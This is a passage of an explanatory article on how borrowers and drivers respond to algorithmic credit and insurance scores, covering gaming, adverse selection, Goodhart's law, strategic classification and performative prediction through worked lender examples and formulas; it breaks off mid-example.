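# How people change their behaviour when AI models score them for credit and insurance

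## What a score measures, and four ways people's responses alter it

A scoring model is a formula that turns facts about a person into a number. A lender or insurer uses the number to decide whether to offer a loan or policy, and at what price. Companies usually derive the formula from data on past customers. For each customer, they record facts at the start, called features (such as card balance, missed payments or hard braking), and what happened later, called the outcome (such as a default or an insurance claim). They then choose the formula that best predicts the outcome from the features.

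Scoring assumes that future customers will resemble past ones, but most past customers were scored with a different formula or not scored at all. Once a score sets the price, people have reasons to change their behaviour, and some customers leave for other companies while new ones join.

### How lenders and insurers build and use scores

In the United States three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold borrowing and repayment records on about nine in ten adults. The two main scores computed from those records are FICO and its rival VantageScore. According to Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*, both come from logistic regressions, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is usually falling 90 days behind on a debt within the next 24 months. If *p* is the estimated probability that a person avoids this, the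 score is

score = A + B × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where A and B are constants that put most people between 300 and 850. Equal steps in the score are therefore not equal steps in risk. A fall from 800 to 700 means a much smaller rise in expected defaults than a fall from 600 to 500.

FICO (2026) publishes rough weights for the features in its score: 35% for payment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for length of credit history, and 10% each for the mix of credit types and for new credit. The score leaves out income, savings, employment and home address. Each lender then sets its own cut-offs, so the lowest interest rate may require a score above 730 at one lender and above 760 at another.

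Bureau scores remain the standard in 2026, with some competition between them. Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* lets mortgage lenders choose between an older FICO score and VantageScore 4.0, and 37% of the conventional applications created in its system in September 2026 included a VantageScore. Many lenders also build their own models. Affirm, which lends shoppers money for purchases at checkout, moved its US business that same month to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026) reports that the model learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, and that it approves some people who have no FICO score. PYMNTS's *Affirm Bets on Where Borrowers Are Headed* (2026) describes the case Affirm had in mind, in which two people have missed the same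 number of payments but one is recovering from a bad year and the other is just starting to slip. Since January, Affirm has also used bank balances and cash-flow trends (Affirm, 2026).

Car insurers score how people drive, using a phone app or a device in the car. Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* lists minutes driven and the number of hard brakes among the factors it scores. A hard brake is one that slows the car by about seven miles per hour in one second. The score can raise or lower the premium. About 13% of car policies in Maryland were in such a programme in 2023, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

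### One lender, four responses

An imaginary lender, Alder, has 1,000 customers and scores them only on whether their card balances are low or high. In Alder's past data, 5% of people with low balances defaulted and 15% of people with high balances did. Alder gives the low-balance group a score of 700 and the high-balance group 600. On that scale, the formula above implies a default rate of 1.5% at 800 and 37% at 500. Each group has 500 customers, so the average score is 650 and Alder expects 100 defaults.

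Alder sets its interest rates by a rule that Gamba and Hennesy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, use for their model lender: the expected return on each loan must just cover the cost of the money. In symbols,

*p*(1 + *i*) + (1 − *p*)*l* = 1 + *r*,

where *i* is the interest rate on the loan, *l* the share of the loan that the lender recovers after a default, and *r* what the lender pays for its own funds. Say Alder pays 4% and recovers half. Before it had a score it charged everyone 10%. With the score it charges 6.8% at 700 and 13.5% at 600.

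A year later, Alder scores its 1,000 customers again. The average score has risen from 650 to 670 because 700 customers now show low balances, up from 500. The model predicts 80 defaults (5% of 700 plus 15% of 300), but the accuracy of that prediction depends on why 200 more customers show low balances.

**Gaming.** Two hundred people moved their card debt to a lender that does not report to the bureaus. They still owe the same amount, and their default rate is still 15%. Alder gets 100 defaults in total.

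**Improvement.** Two hundred people spent less and paid their cards down, and they now default at 5%. Alder gets the 80 defaults that the model predicted. This holds only if high balances were a cause of default. If they were a symptom of something else, such as unsteady work, paying the cards down would not change the risk, and for Alder an honest and difficult effort would have the same result as gaming. FICO's advice to the public includes both kinds of change. Paying bills on time may well make someone a better risk, whereas bunching loan applications into a few weeks only changes how the file looks.

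**A change in who applies.** No individual customer changes, but 200 with high balances leave because of the 13.5% rate, and 200 newcomers with low balances come for the 6.8% rate. If the newcomers are like Alder's existing low-balance customers, Alder gets 80 defaults. But some people seek out a cheap loan because they know of trouble that is not yet in their credit file, such as a coming layoff. Economists call this adverse selection. If the newcomers default at 20%, Alder gets 110 defaults.

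**The effect of the decision itself.** The 500 people with high balances borrowed at 13.5% instead of 10%. Two hundred of them used the loan to clear their cards, so their card balances fall and their scores rise, though they have only swapped one debt for another. The larger repayments push the default rate of all 500 from 15% to 20%. (The 20% is illustrative, and for simplicity the other group's default rate stays at 5% despite its cheaper loans.) Alder gets 125 defaults across both groups. Nobody was trying to raise a score, and the customers are the same people. A FICO score would not directly reflect the larger repayments, because it leaves out the interest rate a person pays.

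| | Default rate at 700 | Default rate at 600 | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 5% | 15% | 100 | 100 |
| Gaming | 7.9% | 15% | 80 | 100 |
| Improvement | 5% | 15% | 80 | 80 |
| Change in who applies | 9.3% | 15% | 80 | 110 |
| Effect of the decision | 9.3% | 20% | 80 | 125 |

The average score is 670 in each of the last four rows, so Alder cannot tell the four responses apart from the average alone. Default records help, but only to a limited extent. If Alder looked only at its high scorers, it could not distinguish adverse selection from the effect of its own prices, because the default rate is 9.3% in both cases. In a real loan book, all four responses happen together in unknown proportions.

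Driving scores raise the same difficulty. A driver can improve a score by leaving the phone at home when traffic is bad, or by actually braking less. Careful drivers may be more likely to sign up. A surcharge may lead someone to drive less or to buy less cover. The Maryland Insurance Administration surveyed insurers with about 90% of the state's car insurance market and found that premiums fell at renewal for 31.2% of monitored policies in 2023 and rose for about 23.6%. These premium changes don't show whether anyone drove better.

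### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down once a government or company starts using it to guide decisions. Card balances, for example, predicted default less well once lenders used them to set prices.

Robert Lucas made a broader point in 1976 about the models governments used to compare economic policies. Patterns in past data reflect what people chose to do under the rules of the time, so a model fitted under one set of rules cannot be relied on to forecast behaviour under another. His argument applies even when nobody is trying to hit a target, so it covers Alder's customers who left for a better rate.

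Gamba and Hennesy work out what Goodhart's law means for a credit model. Their lender fits a model on "clean" data, from borrowers who had no reason to manipulate anything, and then announces that it will use the model to price loans. When the lender refits the model on borrowers who responded to the announcement, the intercept, the slope or both are lower, unless the feature never predicted repayment. Similarly, in Alder's gaming case, the gap in default rates between the two groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 7, because the low-balance group now includes people who are still high risks.

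Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, has worried that real credit scores may have lost some of their old meaning now that borrowers watch them closely and are "working hard to get them up". Gibbs and colleagues quote his remark and say that the gaming of credit data has not been studied enough.

### What the lender wants and what the model predicts

Alder's objective as the designer is to make loans that earn back the 4% it pays for its funds, and it values accurate predictions as a means to that end. The model estimates only how often people with a given card balance defaulted in the past, when everyone paid 10% interest.

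A customer who games the score pays 6.8% interest but has a 15% chance of defaulting, so Alder gets back about $98.30 for every $100 it lends, less than the $104 it needs. Alder loses this money because the score underestimates the customer's risk of default.

Alder earned slightly less from the high-balance group after raising its interest rate. At the old flat rate of 10%, the group returned $101 per $100 lent. Alder's model correctly estimated the group's default rate at 15%, and the pricing rule then raised the interest rate to 13.5%. Defaults rose to 20%, which meant 25 more customers in default, and the return fell to $100.80. Refitting the model would give the correct default rate of 20%, but the pricing rule would then set the interest rate at 17.5%. If that pushes defaults up again, the new estimate will also be out of date. A more accurate model would not solve this, because the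 problem lies in how Alder uses the prediction.

Real lenders also choose their objectives separately from their models. At an investor forum in May, Affirm (2026) described picking a target delinquency rate and then comparing how many purchases different models would let it approve at that rate. The model estimates who will repay, and the company decides how much non-repayment it will accept in exchange for more sales. An insurer has a similar choice. It could use the same driving score to get its customers to crash less, or just to attract people who already drive carefully.

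Gibbs and colleagues note that the ranking of consumers by credit score stays fairly stable through booms and recessions, and suggest reading the score as a ranking. But a lender that sets interest rates also has to know what share of borrowers who score 700 will default under current economic conditions, and that share can change while the ranking stays the same. A score based on payment history also doesn't separate bad luck from carelessness. Someone who missed payments after a mass layoff is scored the same way as someone who could have paid and did not.

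### Four views of the problem

Four bodies of research take up these responses, and each starts from a different one.

Strategic classification, which developed in computer science, is the study of gaming. Researchers assume that each person makes whatever change in features leaves them best off, given the formula and the money and effort the change takes, and they look for scoring rules that still work when everyone does this. In performative prediction, researchers treat the deployed model as one cause of the data the company will collect next, and study whether repeated refitting eventually produces a stable model. Insurance economics, the oldest of the four fields, mainly covers who buys insurance, how much cover they choose, and moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Researchers in causal scoring try to identify which features cause good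 outcomes, so that scores reward people only for changing those.

These views conflict on points of fact. Strategic classification explains little if people do not know what raises their score, and whether they know also affects whether keeping the formula secret does any good. A rise in credit scores might mean that borrowers have become more likely to repay or only that their files look better, and drivers who earn a discount might be driving more safely or only scoring better. All four views usually describe a person responding directly to a formula, although in many markets a loan officer or broker stands between them and has separate reasons to raise the score. The sharpest practical disagreement is over retraining a model on fresh data, the usual remedy when it drifts, which may correct the formula or may only start another round of the same responses.

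## First view: predict the gaming and build it into the scoring rule

Researchers in strategic classification think a lender should account for gaming before it publishes a scoring rule, rather than fix the rule afterwards. The rule these researchers would choose can perform badly on old data.

The approach grew out of work on spam filters and intrusion detection. Some early researchers assumed that whatever the designer of a classifier gained, the people being classified lost. That doesn't suit lending, where approving a reliable borrower is good for both sides. In 2011 Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer modelled the contest as a game in which the designer commits to a rule and the other side then responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the version that most later researchers have used.

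### The game

A lender publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 (approve) or 0 (refuse) for every possible set of features. An applicant has true features *x* and can present different ones, *x′*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x′*), measured as a fraction of what approval is worth to the applicant. The best response is the *x′* that maximises

*f*(*x′*) − *c*(*x*, *x′*).

So an applicant whom the lender would approve anyway changes nothing. Any other applicant finds the lowest-cost set of features that the lender would approve, and adopts it if the cost is below 1.

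Write Δ(*x*) for the features the applicant ends up presenting, and *h*(*x*) for the correct decision. In ordinary model-building, the lender tries to minimise how often *f*(*x*) differs from *h*(*x*). In strategic classification it tries to minimise the strategic loss,

Pr[ *f*(Δ(*x*)) ≠ *h*(*x*) ].

The correct decision depends on *x*, the features before anyone touched them, so the definition treats every change as gaming. Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school selected pupils on that basis, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. (Changes that do make someone a better risk need a different definition, which researchers in causal scoring supply.)

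### A cut-off of 600 or 640

Birch, a second imaginary lender, approves or refuses loans using a single cut-off. Its 2,000 applicants are spread evenly between scores of 500 and 700, with ten at each point. Those at 600 or above are good risks and the rest are bad. Approval is worth $400 to each applicant and raising a score costs $10 a point, so paying to raise a score is worthwhile only up to 40 points.

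The obvious cut-off on old data is 600. Once Birch announces it, everyone who scored between 560 and 600 raises their score to reach it, and Birch approves 400 bad risks. If Birch announces 640 instead, only people who started at 600 or above find it worthwhile to reach the cut-off, so Birch approves all the good risks and none of the bad ones. The 640 cut-off would have looked like a terrible choice if Birch had tested it on old files, because it would have wrongly refused 400 people.

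| Cut-off | Approved, by original score | Bad risks approved | Spent on gaming by good risks | Spent on gaming by bad risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 560 and above | 400 | $0 | $80,000 |
| 620 | 580 and above | 200 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 640 | 600 and above | 0 | $80,000 | $0 |

Applicants spend $80,000 on gaming in every row, because the people who game are always the 400 just below the cut-off. A stricter rule only changes which people are in that group. With the cut-off at 640, all 400 are people who were already good risks and are spending money to prove it.

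### When a designer can find the best rule

Birch can try every cut-off when it uses one score, but with dozens of features there are too many possible rules to try them all. Whether a computer can then find the best rule in a reasonable time depends on how much money or effort gaming takes.

Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for costs they call separable, which have the form

*c*(*x*, *x′*) = max{0, *c*₂(*x′*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

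Here the cost of changing a file is the price of the new file minus the value of the old one, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Every applicant who games the rule therefore aims for the cheapest file that the lender would approve. This means the lender can replace any complicated rule with "approve every file that costs at least *t* to have", and the same people will be approved. To choose *t*, the lender takes a sample of past customers, works out who would have been approved at each *t*, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

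With enough data, this method can get as close as the lender wants to the best result any rule could achieve against gaming, though even that may include many errors. It also works when the true pattern of good and bad risks is too complex for a computer to learn efficiently, because gaming blurs the complex parts anyway.

If each feature has a constant cost per unit, the resulting rule weights features in proportion to how much they cost to change. Oddly for a lender, how well a feature predicted default affects only where the cut-off goes. This is because the cost formula implicitly assumes that a person can let one feature get worse and spend the saving on improving another. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) reject that assumption in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. They point out that a student can pay for test preparation but can't trade a worse record of extracurricular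 activities for a higher test score. In their model, people can only raise features, and they raise whichever one carries the most weight per dollar.

There is probably no fast way to find the best scoring rule for every possible pattern of costs. When a lender approves one kind of file, it also lets in everyone who can afford to imitate it, and the groups let in by different kinds of file overlap. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method, even if the lender already knows the correct decision for every applicant. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no algorithm can reliably find even a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, in a reasonable time unless two classes of problem, P and PLS,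 are the same. Computer scientists generally believe they are different. Both proofs use populations constructed to be difficult. The difficulty does not arise for a lender with one score and one cut-off, but it might for a lender with a large model and many interacting features.

Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They used 15 features and guessed roughly how much changing each one would hurt a spammer. Removing a web address would hurt a lot, for example, because the address is usually the point of the message, whereas adding words would hurt little. They then gave their algorithm a deliberately wrong version of these estimates. It still beat a standard classifier once there was even a small amount of gaming, and a mixture of the two often did better than either. The researchers calculated the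 gaming from their own formula and did not observe how real spammers reacted. The test therefore shows that the method tolerates errors in the estimates, but not whether people respond as the theory assumes.

### Good borrowers pay for the lender's accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, object that the whole programme is built around the lender's interests. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that a good risk would have to pay to be approved:

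burden(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x′*) over all *x′* with *f*(*x′*) = 1 | good risk ].

Birch has 1,000 good risks, so the burden is zero at a cut-off of 600, $20 at 620 and $80 at 640. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever it costs more to reach a higher chance of repayment, any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the ordinary cut-off also puts a larger burden on good risks. Of all the rules worth considering, the most accurate one puts the largest burden on them.

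The researchers then used 301,536 TransUnion credit scores to examine who would bear this burden. Among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so they needed to gain more points to reach any given cut-off. If every point is equally hard to gain, the gap in burden between the two groups widens steadily as the cut-off rises. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed a range of values for how hard each point is to gain, and they did not observe anyone gaming.

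One reply is to use a cutoff below the strictest one. Birch can choose anything from 600 to 640, and moving from 640 to 620 cuts the burden by three quarters while bringing back only half of the bad loans. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing in this way, and suggest that an institution unsure how fast people will learn to game could start with a lenient cutoff and tighten it gradually. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) builds the choice into training by adding a penalty for social harm that the designer can strengthen or weaken.

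Another argument for leniency doesn't depend on the lender's goodwill. Suppose Birch sets the cut-off at 620, then checks whether a different one would fit the incoming files better. At exactly 620 it finds a crowd of people who gamed, half of them good risks and half bad. If it counts both kinds of error equally, it gains nothing by refusing them, so it has no reason to change the rule. The same is true at every cut-off from 620 to 640. These cut-offs are all stable, meaning that refitting on the new files leaves the rule unchanged. Milli and colleagues prove that the stable rules always form a range like this, in which the strictest rule imposes the largest burden.

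Even so, I expect a real lender to drift towards the strict end. Alder, the lender in the earlier example, loses half the loan when a borrower defaults and earns only a few percent when one repays. A lender with those margins would accept a large burden on its good applicants to avoid a few bad loans, because the applicants bear it.

### When gaming costs some people more than others

So far every applicant has paid the same price per point. Hu and colleagues ask what happens when one group pays more because it has less money, less time or worse advice. Birch's applicants might, for example, fall into two equal groups with the same spread of scores. Applicants in Group A still pay $10 a point and can raise their scores by up to 40 points, while those in Group B pay $20 a point and can raise theirs by only 20.

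The right cut-off is 640 for group A and 620 for group B, but Birch has to publish one rule for everybody, since lenders can rarely set separate standards for different social groups. At 640, it refuses 100 good risks from group B who started between 600 and 620 and can't afford to raise their scores to 640. At 620, it refuses no good risks but approves 100 bad risks from group A who started between 580 and 600. Any cut-off between the two produces some of each error, and the total is always 100.

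Hu and colleagues prove that any sensible rule in this setting wrongly approves only people with low costs and wrongly refuses only people with high costs. But Birch's indifference between 620 and 640 depends on evenly spread applicants, equal groups and a constant price per point. If each further point is harder to gain than the last, a lender that counts errors equally prefers the strict end of that range, and all its mistakes are against the disadvantaged group. If each further point is easier to gain, the lender prefers the lenient end.

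A subsidy meant to help group B can leave its members worse off. Suppose Birch's cut-off is 620 and it offers to pay half of group B's gaming costs. Both groups can now raise their scores by up to 40 points, so Birch raises the cut-off to 640 and makes no errors. A group B applicant who started at 610 used to pay $200 to gain 10 points, but now needs 30 points and pays $300 at the subsidised price of $10 each. No one in group B pays less than before, and most of those who have to raise their scores pay more. In group A, some people lose their approval and others pay more to keep it. The subsidy costs Birch $40,000 and prevents 100 bad loans, so Birch comes out ahead if each bad loan would have cost it more than $400.

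Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist and work through several, including one in which the lender chooses the subsidy and the cut-off together to suit itself. The harm comes from the higher cut-off, so a lender that wanted to help could offer the subsidy and promise to keep the cut-off where it was. The lender could also change its objective. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) includes a numerical example with two groups, one less often qualified than the other. Adjusting the weights in the decision-maker's objective made the outcome much less unfair and discouraged manipulation, while slightly reducing the decision-maker's utility.

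### When every point counts

Many lenders and insurers use a score to set prices on a sliding scale, so there is no single cutoff and everyone gains from each extra point. The standard model of this uses a linear score and quadratic costs.

Let the score be β₀ + β·*x*, where β lists the weight on each feature, and suppose that each unit of score is worth one unit of money. Moving from *x* to *x′* costs

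½ (*x′* − *x*)ᵀ *C* (*x′* − *x*),

where the matrix *C* records how hard each feature is to move. Because the cost is quadratic, each step is harder than the one before. People keep going until the gain from one more step, β, equals its cost, *C*(*x′* − *x*). Rearranging gives

*x′* = *x* + *C*⁻¹β.

If changing one feature doesn't affect how hard it is to change another, each feature shifts by its weight divided by its difficulty. For example, card balances and length of credit history might each have a weight of 0.5, with difficulties of 1 and 10. Balances would then improve by 0.5 and recorded history by 0.05, raising the score by 0.275.

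The size of the shift does not depend on the starting point *x*. If everyone has the same costs, everyone's score rises by 0.275, and the lender can recover its old predictions by subtracting 0.275 from every score. The lender loses no information, though borrowers have wasted some effort. Frankel and Kartik (2019) write in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that most of Christopher Hennessy and Charles Goodhart's analysis of how to adjust regressions for manipulation concerns cases like this, where a designer who properly accounts for the manipulation loses nothing.

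Gamba and Hennesy found the same thing in their credit model. When each borrower either manipulates by a fixed amount or not at all, and the feature is a strong predictor, everyone may choose to manipulate. Lowering the intercept then makes the model as accurate as it would be if manipulation were impossible. Manipulation reduces accuracy when some people do it more than others, so a lender can even do better by making the score more sensitive to the feature than the old data would justify, which pushes the last few honest borrowers to manipulate too.

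### Why uneven gaming calls for smaller weights

Frankel and Kartik give each person two hidden traits. One is the natural value of the feature, η, which is what the designer wants to know. The other is gaming ability, γ, which covers skill, money and willingness. The designer sees only

*x* = η + *m*βγ,

where *m* is how easy the feature is to move in general. With one feature and costs that differ between people, this is the same formula as before.

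In an example with *m* equal to 1, one borrower, Ann, has a natural value of 0.6 and never games. Another, Ben, has a natural value of 0.3 and a gaming ability of 0.5. If the weight β is 1, Ben shows 0.8 and ranks above Ann. If the weight is 0.5, gaming is worth half as much to him, so he shows 0.55 and ranks below her. Halving the weight puts them in the right order, which subtracting a constant from both scores could not do.

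How far should the designer go? Frankel and Kartik work out a case in which natural values and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive designer, fitting the model to data from before anyone gamed, uses a weight of 1. Refitting leads eventually to a stable weight of about 0.68. The best weight is lower still, about 0.59. Their formula for the average squared error in this case is (1 − β)² + β⁴, which gives:

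| Weight on the feature | How the designer arrives at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the feature | 1.00 |
| 1 | Fits old data and ignores gaming | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Refits until the model is stable | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Anticipates the response | 0.29 |

The naive rule is no better here than dropping the feature. Most of the improvement comes from accounting for gaming at all, and choosing the best weight instead of the stable one reduces the remaining error by only about 9%. This advantage can be much larger when the people with low natural values are also the most eager to game.

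The best weight is below the stable one because reducing the weight gives everyone less reason to game, which makes the data more informative. A small reduction hardly hurts the fit, since the model fits its data as well as possible at the stable weight.

A designer who does this will be tempted to raise the weight again. With a weight of 0.59, people game less, and a regression on the resulting data gives a weight of about 0.74, so an analyst who didn't know the reason for the lower figure would call it a mistake and correct it. Competition also pushes the weight up. A bank that deliberately underuses credit data will lose business to banks that use all of it, while its restraint has little effect on how borrowers behave, because they are trying to please the whole market. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competitive markets to end up at the stable weight, and see a possible role for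 government in moving them below it. In lending, a company like FICO may be best placed to keep the weight low, because thousands of lenders share its score.

When a score uses several features, this argument implies giving more weight to those that are hard to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should put more weight on the length of a person's credit history and less on current card balances, if balances are easier to manipulate. FICO gives amounts owed twice the weight of length of history. Its weighting could still be right, because balances may predict default much better, and gaming doesn't make a feature less informative if everyone moves it by the same amount. To settle the question, FICO would need to know how much the gaming of each feature varies from person to person.

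### When gaming carries information

Gaming can also help the designer. If the people who game most are the better risks, gaming widens the gap between good and bad risks on the scored feature. In the extreme case, where better risks always find it easier to raise the feature and people differ in no other way, the designer can infer each person's risk exactly from their behaviour. Michael Spence's theory of education as a signal to employers has this structure.

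Gaming ability may also be worth measuring in itself. Someone organised enough to pay down a card just before the lender reports the balance might also be good at remembering due dates. Frankel and Kartik show that a designer who cares enough about gaming ability should put more weight on the feature than the stable model does. If *m* is 1 and the two traits are unrelated, this applies once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the designer wants to measure.

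In credit, there is reason to expect the opposite pattern. Gamba and Hennesy show that the incentive to manipulate falls as a borrower's true quality rises, because interest rates drop more steeply at the bottom of the scale. Under Alder's pricing rule, raising the estimated chance of repayment from 80% to 85% saves a borrower 4 percentage points of interest, but raising it from 95% to 100% saves only 2.8 points.

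The advice to use a smaller weight than the one from the old data is safe only when worse risks don't game more than better ones. If they game a little more, they partly catch up, and differences between people look smaller in the data than they really are. The designer may then need a larger weight than the one from the old data to restore those differences, though the best weight is still below the stable weight.

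### Do people respond like this?

All of these results depend on how people behave, and the cut-off results depend on it most. If Birch announces 640 and everyone gives a best response, 400 applicants will have a score of exactly 640 and nobody at all will have a score between 600 and 640. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, looked for that pattern in real data. (Hardt was also the first author of the original theory.)

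A set of FICO scores from 2003 shows no bunching just above 620, the cut-off lenders then commonly used for prime loans, and no gap just below it. This is weaker evidence against gaming than it looks, because lenders also considered other facts and used different cut-offs, which would blur any bunching. Restaurant ratings on Yelp are a clearer test. Yelp rounds ratings to the nearest half star, so restaurants just below a rounding point have a strong reason to buy a few fake reviews, yet the ratings show no significant jump there.

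New York's high school exit exams did show jumps at the pass marks, but these arose because teachers raised some marks to a pass during grading. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The theory described the teachers well, since they knew the rule and could set marks exactly, but not the pupils, who had just as much at stake but much less control. Most borrowers are more like the pupils. In a field experiment in Kenya, even people given the exact formula changed the features it used by widely varying amounts.

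Some people change their behaviour but fall just short of the cut-off, and small repairs to the theory don't explain this. If changing is harder for some people than for others, that affects who changes but not where they end up. If people are only roughly rational, some will overshoot the cut-off, but the theory still predicts that nobody will make the effort to change and stop just short of it.

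The error matters because it makes the lender too cautious. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, among a broad class of ways people might behave, assuming perfect best responses gives the strictest cut-off and so the heaviest burden on good risks. Suppose only a quarter of Birch's applicants respond to the rule. A cut-off of 640 refuses 300 good risks, whereas the naive cut-off of 600 would approve 100 bad ones, so Birch makes three times as many mistakes by preparing for gaming as it would by ignoring it. A few people who don't respond are also enough to stop repeated refitting from settling on a stable cut-off.

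In their alternative, called noisy response, each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. Some overshoot the cut-off and others fall short, so the artificial gap below it disappears. The best cut-off is then less strict than it would be if everyone responded perfectly. A lender could gather information about individuals to estimate the size of these errors and how much money or effort gaming takes, then calculate a cut-off before trying it on the public. Other researchers have changed the assumption about what people know. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), for instance, assumes that applicants have only beliefs about which of several rules the lender is using.

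This criticism weakens the advice about weights less than the advice about cut-offs. Frankel and Kartik assume that people change a feature more when it carries more weight. Differences in how much people change it could come from confusion as easily as from skill, but in both cases the differences add noise that a smaller weight reduces. Their proofs don't cover nonlinear scores, including those from models like the transformer that Affirm now uses, where the reward for changing one feature depends on everything else in the file.

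## Second view: treat the deployed model as a cause of the behaviour it predicts

Researchers in performative prediction describe only how the data change when the model changes, and try to avoid relying on a theory of how each applicant responds to a score. They do this because a lender rarely knows why a borrower's file changed, but it can see that files and defaults differ under different models.

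Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out this approach in *Performative Prediction*. In their credit example, a bank charges high interest rates that help cause the defaults it predicted. A theory of gaming would not account for this effect. The name comes from philosophy, where a performative sentence such as "I apologise" carries out an act instead of describing one, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

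### The distribution map

Let θ stand for the settings of a model, such as the weights on its features. The distribution map D(θ) gives the mix of features and outcomes that a lender would find after deploying model θ. For Alder, the imaginary lender with high-balance and low-balance customers, this mix changed after it switched from charging everyone 10% to pricing by score.

The map covers all four responses in Alder's example, including a change in who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) includes an artificial lending market in which higher rates drive away lower-risk borrowers, and up to 80% of the remaining applicants come from a riskier pool. In this market, a person with a given risk score is as likely to default as before. Strategic classification is the special case in which everyone chooses their best response to the model.

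Ordinary model-building looks for the lowest average error on one fixed set of data. Performative risk is the average error on the data that the model's own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(*z*; θ) ], where *z* comes from D(θ).

Here *z* is one person's features and outcome, and ℓ(*z*; θ) is the error that model θ makes on that person. Because people respond to the deployed model, changing θ changes their behaviour as well as the predictions.

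A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model the lender could deploy has a lower performative risk. For Birch, the lender with a single cut-off, every cut-off from 620 to 640 was stable, but only 640 was performatively optimal, because it was the only one that produced no errors.

A lender can check stability by fitting a new model to the data it already has and seeing whether it beats the current one on that data. To check optimality, it would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

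### When retraining settles down

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered in 1954 that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true even after it is published (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 review, also titled *Performative Prediction*). Retraining is a way to search for such a forecast, but it can fail to find one.

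When Alder raised its rate for high-balance customers from 10% to 13.5%, their default rate went from 15% to 20%. Suppose defaults keep rising by the same amount for each point added to the rate. Alder refits its model and charges 17.5%, and defaults reach about 26%. The next refit raises the rate to 22.7% and defaults to 33%, and the one after that raises the rate to 30.8%. The rate never settles. If defaults had risen only half as fast, it would have settled at about 18%, with 21% of the group defaulting.

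The key factor is how strongly the prediction affects the outcome. In the runaway case, raising the predicted default rate from 15% to 20% raises the actual rate by nearly six points, compared with about three in the milder case.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / β.

- **ε** is the sensitivity of the population. If two models differ by a distance *d*, the data they produce differ by at most ε*d*. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the records in one set to turn it into the other.
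- **β** limits how much a change in one person's record can change the slope of the error. The slope tells the training procedure which way to adjust the model.
- **γ** measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. If the curve is a steep-sided bowl, tilting it slightly barely moves the bottom.

The proof follows one round of retraining. Take two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the two error curves differ by at most βε*d*. Because each curve bends at a rate of at least γ, their lowest points are at most βε*d*/γ apart. Those lowest points are the two retrained models. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When that number is below 1, mathematicians call the process a contraction, and it draws every starting model towards the same place. After *k* rounds,

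distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ × starting distance.

If Alder fits its model by minimising squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This means one extra point of predicted default must cause less than one extra point of actual default.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can go wrong if any of the conditions fails. In a lending version of one of their toy examples, a bank helps every borrower whose predicted risk of default is at least 50%. The help always works, and borrowers without it always default. If the bank predicts that everyone will default, it helps everyone and nobody defaults. It then retrains and predicts that nobody will default, so it helps nobody and everyone defaults. Retraining switches between the two predictions forever.

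A model may still settle when the condition fails. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation on 18,357 real credit records from a public data-science competition. They assumed borrowers could adjust three of the ten features, including how much of their available credit they used. Retraining settled within a few rounds at low sensitivity but failed to settle at high sensitivity. They also tried a slower method that adjusts the model by one small step per round. It too settled at low sensitivity, even though none of their settings satisfied the condition in that method's convergence theorem.

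### Lower error through worse outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues use an example with two groups to show how stable and optimal models differ. They describe it as a biased coin, and Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) retell it as a lending problem in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*. Here the outcome is default. Each borrower has one feature *x*, equal to +1 in the risky group and −1 in the safe group, and

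chance of default = ½ + (μ + εθ)*x*,

predicted chance = ½ + θ*x*.

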